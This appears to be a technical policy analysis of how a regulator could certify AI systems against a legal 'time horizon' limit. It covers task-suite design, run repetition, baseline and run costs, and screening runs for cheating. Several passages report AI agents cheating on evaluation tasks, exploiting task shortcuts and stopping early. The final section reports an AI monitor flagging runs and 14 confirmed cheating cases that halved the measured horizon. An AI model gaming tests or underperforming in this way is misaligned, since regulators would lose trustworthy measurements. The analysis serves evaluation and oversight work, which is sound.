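### Using lengths on both sides of the limit

Textbook advice appears to contradict the rule that tasks at the limit are best. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends placing observations on the two shoulders of a logistic curve, and warns against putting them all at the point where half the subjects respond, because the experimenter in its example wants to know the whole curve, including its slope. Khuri and colleagues similarly note that when an experiment homes in on one point, no method can estimate the slope there accurately if all the observations cluster around it.

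According to *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), the best two-point design for estimating the midpoint and slope together puts half the observations at log-odds of 1.5434 and half at -1.5434, or success rates of about 82% and 18%. At a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 8 hours, the tasks would be 1 h 21 min and about 48 hours long.

This design needs about 122 tasks to locate the horizon as well as 71 tasks of 8 hours each would, or 72% more. It also estimates a single system's slope poorly. The standard error would be about 0.09, so a true slope of 0.6 could easily come out anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. A regulator who wants the slope would do better to pool data from many systems, as METR does for its shared slope.

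METR's suite also has no 48-hour tasks. Biedermann and colleagues studied an equivalent problem in drug trials, where safety rules out the highest doses. They found that when the ideal upper dose is outside the permitted range, the best design uses the highest dose allowed. For METR's suite, that would mean using the longest tasks, which take just under 30 hours.

Even a regulator with no interest in the slope has a reason to use task lengths on both sides of the limit, because errors in the assumed slope can then cancel out. Suppose the limit is 8 hours, and half the tasks take 4 hours and half take 16. At a slope of 0.6, a system at the limit completes 65% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones, or 50% overall. At a slope of 0.4, it completes 60% and 40%, which is still 50% overall. The logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so the effective limit stays at 8 hours whatever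 the slope.

Clearing the 4-hour system would take about 77 of these mixed tasks, compared with 71 tasks of exactly 8 hours, which nobody could write to order. A regulator can therefore use tasks between 4 and 16 hours long, if their lengths balance around 8 hours on the logarithmic scale. The balance fails if difficulty stops rising in a straight line somewhere in that range, so the regulator should check the tasks shorter and longer than 8 hours separately as results accumulate.

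### When the suite runs out of long tasks

METR's estimates become less precise as a system's horizon approaches the length of the longest available tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, implying a standard error of 0.69 doublings, compared with 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.5.

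This imprecision doesn't matter under an 8-hour limit, because the test counts a system as over the limit unless the results show otherwise, and even the lower end of the interval is above 8 hours.

If the limit were 40 hours, the pass mark would be about 18 hours with a standard error of 0.69. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" would then not settle whether the model passes, because an estimate of 16 hours would clear it but an estimate of 20 hours would not.

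The regulator could fall back on 16-hour tasks, the longest that METR considers reliable, and extrapolate upwards. At a slope of 0.6, a system at a 40-hour limit completes 69% of these tasks, and a test with about 71 of them would clear a system with a 20-hour horizon 80% of the time. If the slope were actually 0.5, the same 69% threshold would correspond to a limit of 48 hours. This extrapolation is riskier than the one from 2 hours to 8, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and so no evidence that the straight line continues beyond that point.

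Adding long tasks is the only effective way to bring down the upper end of a wide interval. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, which might also have narrowed the interval. To check, it ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software. The interval was 106 to 1,258 minutes, as wide as the original one, so the change of tasks is the likely cause of the narrowing. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, so the long tasks may not be the only reason.

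With the larger suite, METR's intervals for two versions of GPT-4 became slightly wider, measured in doublings. Both versions have horizons of about 4 minutes, and an 8-hour task gives almost no information about a system that is nearly certain to fail it. A regulator who adds tasks should therefore count only those within a few doublings of the limit.

### Limits at 80% and 99% reliability

Legislators might prefer to base the limit on a success rate above 50%. A system that fails half its tasks may seem too unreliable to worry about. In its post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) also notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

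The table compares three versions of an 8-hour limit, all tested with 8-hour tasks at a slope of 0.6. The last column gives the 50% horizon of a system exactly at each limit.

| Success rate in the law | Tasks if the system is a factor of 2 below | Tasks if it is a factor of 1.1 below | 50% horizon of a system at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | about 3,600 | 8 h |
| 80% | 86 | about 5,500 | about 40 h |
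| 99% | about 1,170 | about 87,000 | about 1,600 h |

For a system close to the limit, the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate that defines the limit. That product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the 80% limit needs about 1.6 times as many tasks as the 50% limit, and the 99% limit needs about 25 times as many. The ratios are smaller for a system whose time horizon is half the limit, because its success rate at the 80% and 99% limits is nearer to 50%, where each task gives more information.

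The last column matters more to someone drafting a law than the number of tasks. A law that restricted systems with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would not restrict a system that completes half of all tasks that take a person 30 hours. If the law used a 99% horizon of 8 hours instead, it would apply only to systems that could complete half of all tasks that take a person nearly ten months of full-time work. That figure assumes the straight line holds that far, which nobody can check.

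A 99% limit is impractical for other reasons too. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a smaller set could easily contain none of the tasks it would fail. Even with 300 tasks at the limit, a system would need a 99% horizon three to four times shorter than the limit to have an 80% chance of passing a certification test.

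METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon only works if far fewer than 1% of the tasks are faulty. If 2% were faulty, no system would appear to succeed more than 98% of the time, and METR would estimate every 99% horizon as zero.

Impossible tasks favour the developer in a certification test, because failures count towards clearance. If 2% of tasks were impossible, a test of an 8-hour limit at 50% success would have an effective limit of 8 h 23 min. At 80% success, the effective limit would be just over 9 hours. At 99% success, the test would not work, because even a perfect system would score only 98%, so a large enough test would clear it.

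An 80% limit is feasible, but a regulator could not simply use METR's published 80% horizons. METR fits the whole range of success rates with a curve that has only two parameters, the horizon and the slope. As METR points out, a system that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter published 80% horizon. Under a legal limit, this would reward a developer for improving its system on the tasks that most concern the legislature. Testing on tasks as long as the limit avoids the problem, because the regulator only has to compare the success rate on those tasks with 80%.

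An 80% limit could also let the regulator legitimately use short tasks. At a slope of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1 h 37 min. If the law set its limit at that 80% horizon, the regulator could test systems against it with 86 tasks of that length and would not need to assume a slope to set the pass mark. The legislature would have assumed one instead when it chose 1 h 37 min to stand for 8 hours. If that slope were wrong, the law would be stricter or laxer on long tasks than intended, but the test would still apply the limit as written, with a false-clearance rate of 5%.

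## Deciding how often to repeat each task

The task counts so far assume that the system attempts each task once. An AI system can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR repeats each task six to eight times. Repeating a task also seems cheaper for a regulator than adding one, because nobody has to create a new task or collect a human baseline for it.

Clearing the 4-hour system takes 69 tasks with one run each. If a developer instead offers seven 8-hour tasks, each run ten times, the regulator still gets 70 results. But if the system fails one of those tasks every time, the regulator learns almost nothing from the ninth and tenth failures about how the system would do on other 8-hour tasks. The seven tasks may also be unusually hard, and no number of repeats would correct for that.

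### What a repeat run adds

A 50% success rate on 2-hour tasks could mean that the system always completes half of them and never completes the rest, or that it has an even chance on every one. Repeating a task adds no information in the first case, but is as informative as running a new task in the second. METR puts real systems "somewhere in between".

The *run correlation*, *r*, measures how far a system is from the coin toss. Each task of a given length has its own success rate for the system, and *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between those rates. It is 1 if outcomes depend only on the task, and 0 if they depend only on chance between runs. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the observed success rate near 50% is

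$$\frac{0.25}{n}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

Repeats shrink only the second term in the brackets, so the number of tasks needed is the single-run number multiplied by *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. This is Miller's formula again, with ω² equal to 0.25*r* and σ² equal to 0.25(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.7, the developer's 70 runs give about as much information as 9.6 tasks run once each. A regulator who treated them as 70 independent results would clear a system exactly at the limit about 27% of the time instead of 5%.

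Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this common mistake in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. In simulations based on three of the models, a 95% interval that treated all the runs as independent contained the true success rate on problems of that kind only 60% to 72% of the time.

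### How strongly runs of one task agree

The best evidence on *r* for long tasks comes from METR's results for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, *r* would be 0.67. If its chances on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, *r* would be 0.78.

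Some tasks show all successes or all failures only because METR ran them a handful of times. Fitting a smooth beta distribution of success rates allows for this, and gives an *r* of about 0.70 if METR made six runs per task and 0.74 if it made eight. Differences in task length between 90 minutes and 3 hours account for less than 1% of the variation.

If runs were independent, six runs of a task with a 50% success rate would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often runs agreed across METR's whole data set, which includes many tasks so short or so long that a system will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were.

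Using the correlation parameter from their statistical model as *r* would give too few tasks. That parameter measures how much runs agree after accounting for how difficult the task is for AI systems in general. A task that every system fails raises *r* but not the parameter, so the parameter can't be larger than *r*.

In the March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR set the variation between tasks of the same length at a level equivalent to an *r* of 0.1 for one of its alternative curves. It chose this value for the exercise and did not estimate it. A designer who used it would conclude that running each task six times reduces the number of tasks needed from 69 to 17. If *r* were really 0.7, that 17-task test would have a false-clearance rate of about 17%.

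Other benchmarks mostly give values close to GPT-5's. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools, and on a sample of FRAMES, which asks for facts scattered over several documents.

| Tasks and systems | Runs per task | Run correlation |
|---|---|---|
| METR tasks of 90 min to 3 h, GPT-5 | 6 to 8 | about 0.7 |
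| LeetCode problems, 14 models | 5 | 0.59 to 0.95, median 0.74 |
| GAIA, GPT-5 with web search | 64 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| GAIA, GPT-4o with web search | 64 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| FRAMES, 8 model set-ups | 64 | 0.50 to 0.74 |

The lowest correlation, 0.30, is for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it succeeded 7% of the time. A test at the limit concerns systems that succeed about half the time. On the same questions, GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time and had a correlation of 0.63. On LeetCode, the five models that solved 45% to 60% of the problems had correlations from 0.65 to 0.83.

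None of these figures is for 8-hour tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped every GAIA attempt after two minutes, and the LeetCode models wrote each answer in one go. Both benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, which raises the correlation above what it would be among tasks of one length. Zhou and colleagues set the randomness of the models' output low and warn that a higher setting would lower the correlation. An 8-hour task also gives a system more chances to make random errors, which could lower the correlation too. The calculations below use a correlation of 0.7, but 0.5 would not be surprising.

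### How many tasks repeats can save

When *r* is 0.7, running each task six times reduces the number of tasks needed by 25%. Testing the 4-hour system then takes 52 tasks instead of 69, and would still take about 48 with unlimited runs. The table shows how the reduction depends on the correlation.

| Runs per task | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 52 | 59 | 66 |
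| 3 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
| 6 | 40 | 52 | 63 |
| Unlimited | 35 | 48 | 62 |

Running each task a second time reduces the number of tasks needed by more than all the runs after the third combined. Going from the six runs per task that METR uses to the eight it used earlier would save only one task. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar result for confidence intervals. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model in their data, and by 23% for the model whose results varied most from run to run.

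Repeat runs can do little to make up for having too few tasks. Even if METR's 31 existing tasks of 8 hours or more all took exactly 8 hours and were unrelated to one another, a test with one run of each would have about a 50% chance of showing that the 4-hour system is below the limit. Six runs of each would raise that to about 60%, and unlimited runs to about 62%.

### Tasks from the same family

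The resemblance between tasks of one family can be added to the same formula. If a bank has *m* tasks in each family and the correlation between runs of two different tasks from one family is *c*, the number of tasks needed is the single-run number multiplied by

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K} + (m-1)\,c$$

If each family has three tasks, about METR's average, and *c* is 0.3, running each task six times cuts the number of tasks needed for the 4-hour system from 110 to 93. That is a 16% reduction instead of 25%, because repeat runs don't make tasks in the same family any less similar.

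Some of METR's families have as many as 20 tasks, which at the same *c* are worth about three unrelated ones. METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, which gives a family of 20 the weight of about 4.5 unrelated tasks. That would be ideal if *c* were about 0.18. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the weights also determine what the test measures. Weighting all tasks equally measures performance on a randomly drawn task, while weighting all families equally measures performance on a randomly drawn family. METR's weights fall between the two, and a statute would have to specify its own.

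METR resamples families, tasks and runs, which accounts for all three sources of random variation in the formula. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each interval. Resampling the runs counts some of the run-to-run variation twice, because the averages of the resampled tasks already include it, but Zhou and colleagues found that this widened their intervals by less than 5%.

### What happens when only the runs change

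In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old task suite with both platforms. Because the tasks were the same, the differences between each model's two horizons come from the platforms and from random variation between runs.

| System | Horizon on Vivaria (min) | Horizon on Inspect (min) | Difference in doublings | Standard error implied by METR's interval |
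|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The two horizons typically differ by 0.36 doublings. Both contribute to the difference, so each has a chance error of about 0.25 doublings if the platforms are equivalent. On average, the variance from this error is less than a fifth of the variance that METR's intervals imply. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, which a rerun doesn't change.

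Even a fifth is probably an overestimate of the share of variance due to chance between runs, which should be about 5% with eight runs per task and an *r* of 0.7. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR takes this as a sign that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, so part of the difference between their two results isn't chance. When METR repeated the comparison for three models on the new suite, the horizons differed by 1, 1 and 3 minutes. These samples of five and three pairs are small, but they agree with the evidence from unanimous runs that the choice of tasks matters far more than chance between runs.

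### The cheapest number of runs

How often to repeat depends on the price of a new task relative to the price of a run. If a task costs *c*ₜ to create and time, and each run costs *c*ᵣ, a test costs *n*(*c*ₜ + *Kc*ᵣ). The number of tasks, *n*, is proportional to *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*. More runs raise the cost per task and lower the number of tasks, and the total cost is lowest at

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\times\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

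Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule in different notation. With an *r* of 0.7, a second run per task is worthwhile when a new task costs more than about five times as much as a run. METR's choice of six runs per task is cheapest when a new task costs 84 times as much as a run, and eight runs are cheapest when it costs about 150 times as much. Human baselines make long tasks expensive to create, but long runs of a frontier model are expensive too, so the ratio of task cost to run cost could be far lower for 8-hour tasks than for 10-minute ones.

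A wrong guess at the ratio adds little to the cost of a test. The next table shows how much more a test costs than it would with the ideal number of runs, when *r* is 0.7.

| Cost of a task ÷ cost of a run | Cheapest number of runs | Extra cost with 1 run | With 3 runs | With 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 60% | 163% |
| 10 | 2 | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 7 | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 37% | 10% | 3% |

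When a task costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as a run, running each task three times costs at most 10% more than using the ideal number of runs. Three is therefore a sensible default for a regulator who has to commission new tasks.

If the regulator already owns a large bank of suitable tasks, creating tasks costs nothing extra, and the cheapest plan is to run as many different tasks as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs. When differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as chance differences between runs of the same task, 100 tasks run 4 times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each. They add that once every available task is in use, only repeats can improve precision. METR is in this position with its long tasks, and this justifies six or eight runs per task better than the cost formula does.

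Even a regulator with plenty of tasks should run some of them more than once, because it can't estimate *r* from one run per task. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems predicted the correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

The variance of the tasks' observed success rates includes some chance variation from the runs, which the analyst has to subtract before estimating the correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues don't subtract it, and their estimate for GPT-5 on GAIA's easiest questions falls from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64. If the true correlation were 0.774, omitting the subtraction would produce exactly 0.797 with two runs. The error is larger when the correlation is low. With two runs, a true value of 0.5 would come out as 0.6.

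### If the law names the tasks

All these counts treat the test tasks as a sample from a wider class, such as all software tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. A legislature could instead define the horizon as performance on an official list of tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws this distinction more generally in *New Report*, its summary of a February 2026 technical publication. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's success rate on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its success rate on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

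If only the listed tasks count, the choice of tasks adds no error. The multiplier *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K* loses its first term, so with six runs per task and an *r* of 0.7 it falls from 0.75 to 0.05. In the last column below, the system's horizon is the one it would show on the listed tasks after unlimited runs.

| Horizon | Sample, 1 run per task | Sample, 6 runs per task | Official list, 6 runs per task |
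|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 69 | 52 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 h 20 min | 201 | 151 | 10 |
| 6 h 24 min | 663 | 497 | 33 |
| 7 h 16 min | 3,633 | 2,725 | 182 |

On a fixed list of tasks, the system at 6 h 24 min needs 33 tasks instead of 497. The one at 7 h 16 min, which would otherwise need more tasks than any existing suite has, needs fewer than METR already has. Repeating a task on a fixed list also helps as much as adding a new one, because only the total number of runs matters. Zhou and colleagues' data show the same gap between measuring success on a fixed list and on tasks of that kind. GPT-4.1's 95% interval is 4 percentage points wide for its success rate on the 99 problems themselves and 18 points wide for its success rate on problems of that kind.

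Repeat runs make the verdict more precise only for the tasks on the list. Suppose a regulator draws an official list of 33 tasks at random from all 8-hour software tasks. At an *r* of 0.7, a system's success rate on the list typically differs from its rate on the whole class by about 7 percentage points, or a factor of 1.4 in horizon. For a given system, the 8-hour limit on the list might therefore be equivalent to a limit of 5 h 40 min or 11 h 10 min on the whole class. A system whose horizon is 6 h 24 min on the whole class would have about a one-in-four chance of being over the limit on the list, and a system with a 10-hour horizon would have the same chance of being under it. When the list puts a system on the wrong side of the limit, adding runs makes the regulator more confident in the wrong verdict.

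Part of this error would be the same for every developer. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, so a list of unusually hard tasks would shorten most systems' measured time horizons, and the "8 hours" in the statute would in effect mean something longer. The rest of the error depends on the system and can change which side of the limit it falls on. Two official lists that differed only in METR's public tasks, about 15% of the suite, would put Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours and at 7 h 11 min.

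A fixed list would also make any update to the tasks a change in the law. METR's January 2026 update raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, o3's by 29% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%, and METR attributes these changes mainly to the tasks and to chance between runs. Because the increases differed so much, no single factor could convert a limit from the old list to the new one. The legislature would have to choose a new number of hours or accept that some systems would exceed the limit even though the systems themselves had not changed.

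A regulator who treats the tasks as a sample has to say what they are a sample of. METR acknowledges that it has updated its pool without rigid selection criteria, and that the update showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks. A statute that required a verdict about 8-hour software work in general would need a written definition of that work and a random draw of tasks from it. Without both, the 497 tasks would give a precise estimate for an undefined class of work.

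## What the test costs as the limit gets longer

Someone has to write those 497 tasks, check that they work and time skilled people on them before an AI system attempts any. After the system's runs, someone has to look for cheating. People do most of this work, and nearly all of it takes longer when the tasks are longer, so a test costs more when the limit is longer. METR has published enough about its own practice for a rough estimate of what each part costs.

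The calculations here assume a wage of $150 an hour. METR (2026) uses this rate in a July study comparing the research costs of AI systems and people, because it matches a $300,000 salary for a junior AI researcher. METR has probably paid less for baselines, which are timed human attempts at tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of Kwa et al. (2025) puts METR's spending on baselines at over $150,000. The paper used 2,529 hours of baselines, so if the two figures cover the same attempts, METR spent roughly $60 an hour. At that wage, the human costs below would be 60% lower.

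### Writing and checking a task

METR's *Bounty*, a call for new tasks that METR marked as out of date in March 2024, offered contributors three times the cost of paying a person to complete the task. A contributor would earn $3,000 for a task that takes a $100-an-hour engineer 10 hours, or $4,500 with a bonus for testing an ability that METR's other tasks covered poorly. At $150 an hour and without the bonus, the payment would be $3,600 for an 8-hour task, $18,000 for a 40-hour task and $72,000 for a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work.

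Much of this money pays for checking the tasks. METR required someone other than the author to work through each task, and expected checking to take a substantial share of the total labour. Checking is needed because a system can fail when the instructions are ambiguous or the scoring program has a bug, or succeed through a shortcut the author overlooked, and such results don't measure its capability.

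Paying by length also gives contributors a reason to exaggerate it. The contributor who wrote the *Notes* says that METR's estimate for their task rested mainly on hours reported by a tester they had recruited, and that both earned more if the estimate was higher. METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If a task labelled 8 hours really takes 5, it is too easy for the test, and an AI system under the limit could fail certification because it succeeds too often. A regulator could avoid this incentive by setting the fee before anyone measures the length.

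Writing several variants of each task doesn't save money here. With three tasks per family, a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes and six runs of each task, clearing the 4-hour system takes 93 tasks instead of 52. The regulator has to time people on every variant, so even if the second and third variants cost nothing to write, it would pay about $558,000 for writing and baselines, compared with $437,000 for 52 unrelated tasks.

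### Timing people

METR records the screens and audio of its baseliners to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on the longer task sets, out of 558 attempts according to the main text or about 460 according to an appendix. The success rate was therefore 51% or about 62%, depending on the count, and it was often below 50% on the longer tasks.

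Kwa and colleagues blame some of these failures on the pay scheme. A contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to the baseliners and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low.

Failed attempts cost money, but METR can't use their times to estimate a task's length. If half of all attempts succeed, four attempts per task yield two usable times on average, and 6% of tasks get none. If 30% succeed, 24% of tasks get none. At a 50% success rate, collecting four successful attempts takes eight attempts on average, which doubles the cost.

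The 8-hour cap can also make long tasks look shorter than they are. The *Notes* point out that a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would get about the same measured length as one that takes 1 to 10 hours, because only the people who finish within the cap count. The contributor's own task never had a successful baseline.

METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, down from 6 before it enlarged the suite in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even the enlarged suite is nearly saturated and that METR needs still longer tasks. The paper author who gave the $150,000 figure says METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. The author wished for baselines on every task, but expected that before METR had them, it would adopt a different way of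 arguing that systems are safe.

RE-Bench suggests a cheaper method for a test at a fixed limit. METR gave each person 8 hours on a RE-Bench task and told them to score as high as they could. It then set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. Nobody fails, so every attempt produces a usable result, and the task's length is 8 hours by design. The method works only for tasks scored on a scale, and a pass mark based on four people would be noisy. METR also let these people use AI tools, which may have raised the mark.

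### The baseline bill

Four baseline attempts at an 8-hour task take 32 hours and cost $4,800. With six runs per task and a run correlation of 0.7, a test needs 52 tasks to clear the 4-hour system 80% of the time. The baselines for those tasks cost about $250,000 and take 1,664 hours, about two-thirds of all the baseline time in METR's 2025 paper.

The next table shows the same calculation for limits of 40 and 160 hours. The number of tasks stays the same if the slope is still 0.6 at those limits, which nobody has checked.

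| Times below the limit | Tasks | 8-hour limit | 40-hour limit | 160-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | $250,000 | $1.2 million | $5.0 million |
| 1.5 | 151 | $720,000 | $3.6 million | $14.5 million |
| 1.25 | 497 | $2.4 million | $11.9 million | $47.7 million |
| 1.1 | 2,725 | $13.1 million | $65 million | $262 million |

These figures assume that the regulator pays for every attempt in full. People who give up early would cost less, but a regulator who wanted four successes per task would have to pay for more attempts.

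A regulator can reduce the bill by timing fewer people on each task. If half of all attempts succeed, as before, stopping at the first success means paying for two attempts per task on average instead of four. Each task's measured length is then less accurate, and by METR's estimate of how much single attempts vary, testing the 4-hour system would take about 64 tasks instead of 59. Both figures are higher than 52 because they allow for errors in the lengths. Writing and baselines together would cost about $384,000 instead of $496,000. The saving is valid only if the errors in the lengths are random, because a bias shared by all the tasks would in effect shift the limit.

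### What an AI run costs

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task. This was the largest budget METR had used, partly because the software interface made its scaffold consume more tokens per action. The model used the extra tokens productively but gained little beyond 5 million. A run that used the whole budget would cost $64 at an average of $2 per million tokens, or $320 at $10 per million. All 312 runs of the 52-task test would then cost about $20,000 to $100,000, well below the price of the baselines.

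Other evidence points to much higher costs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), divides the cost of a run by the length of the task in human hours. He takes the costs from a METR chart that shows how each system's time horizon grows with spending. Each system's lowest cost per hour, at what Ord calls its "sweet spot", ranges from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The chart's figure for human engineers is about $120 an hour.

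Systems cost far more per hour when they work at the limit of their ability. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of 2 hours. o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Testers have to pay these higher rates in a certification test, because a system that runs out of money may fail a task it could have completed, and failures count towards clearing it.

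Ord warns that the figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated their prices from an older model's. His chart also covers only a few systems, none with a horizon near 8 hours.

Ord finds moderate evidence in the same chart that the hourly cost of reaching the longest horizons is rising exponentially. Developers report the opposite trend. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms earlier and competing models while using fewer tokens at a lower estimated cost. Anthropic makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, which matches earlier performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither claim is about METR's tasks.

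Both trends can be real. In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) separates the score a system reaches at very high spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Ord's argument is about the first, and the developers' claims are mostly about the second. For a regulator with a fixed 8-hour limit, the second matters more over time, because the earliest systems to approach 8 hours may be expensive to run, but later ones should reach the same horizon for less. If the legislature kept raising the limit to follow the best systems, the regulator would keep paying frontier prices.

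### How much a system may spend

METR's method assumes that a system's success rate eventually levels off as its token budget grows. The July note points out that if the rate never levels off, the score at the plateau is undefined.

METR's study of research costs gives a reason to doubt that performance always levels off as spending rises. METR had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made no real progress. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars.

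In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was for experiments on graphics processors, not for the model's tokens. METR gave each model continuous access to 32 processors and thinks it probably used them inefficiently. Two prolific human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their entries. A regulator could avoid most of this expense by leaving out tasks that need such experiments, but the test would then provide little evidence about AI research, which may be the kind of work that worries the legislature most.

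If a system's success rate keeps rising with spending, its time horizon has no single value, so the law has to set a budget as well as a number of hours. A low budget would favour developers, since their systems would fail more tasks. A simple rule would be to let a system spend as much on each run as a person would earn for the task. At $150 an hour, this allows $1,200 per run for an 8-hour limit, $6,000 for a 40-hour limit and $24,000 for a 160-hour limit. METR's most expensive runs cost as much as 67 hours of human work.

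METR found that agents often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard, so its software prompted them to continue until they reached a large token limit. A certification test would need to do the same, because a large budget alone isn't enough to get a system's best performance.

### When runs cost more than baselines

At $150 an hour, four baselines cost $600 for each hour of task length. Six runs cost more than the baselines if each run costs over $100 per hour of task length, or $800 for an 8-hour task. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 and o3 cost more than $100 per hour near their full horizons and well under that at their sweet spots. If a rule let a system spend as much as a person would earn, six runs at the full allowance would cost one and a half times as much as the baselines, at any limit.

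When runs are expensive, the regulator can use fewer of them. The next table shows the cost of writing tasks, collecting baselines and running the system, using the rule for the cheapest number of runs. The test has an 80% chance of clearing the system with a 4-hour time horizon under an 8-hour limit.

| Cost of a run per hour of task length | Example from Ord | Total with 6 runs per task | Cheapest number of runs | Total at that number |
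|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $470,000 | 6 | $470,000 |
| $40 | o3 at its sweet spot | $540,000 | 3 | $510,000 |
| $120 | GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $740,000 | 2 | $610,000 |
| $350 | o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $1.3 million | 1 | $770,000 |

METR's six runs per task are the cheapest choice when runs cost about $13 an hour. At $350 an hour, six runs would cost $540,000 more than a single run of each task. With one run per task, runs cost more than human baselines only above $600 an hour, nearly twice the highest figure that Ord reports. A test with a sensible number of runs should therefore spend more on people than on AI systems, unless the tasks need a lot of computing.

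If a run's cost grows in proportion to task length, the ratio of run costs to baseline costs is the same at every limit. Ord's figures suggest that, for any one system, run costs grow faster than task length, since GPT-5's hourly cost rises about ninefold between 45-minute and 2-hour tasks. If the hourly cost also rises with the limit, runs will make up a larger share of the total cost at a 160-hour limit than at an 8-hour one.

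METR's study also recommends scoring optimisation problems by degree, because a pass-or-fail mark discards information and a graded score can reveal differences between systems with fewer runs. The regulator would save money but would have to convert the scores into hours. A limit defined by 50% success also doesn't specify how to treat a system that half-completes every task.

### Reviewing the runs

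Reviewing runs for cheating costs little relative to its effect on the estimated time horizon. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used another AI model to screen 385 runs. The screen flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated horizon by nearly half a doubling, from about 3 h 48 min to 2 h 45 min. In a separate check, the same screen caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models.

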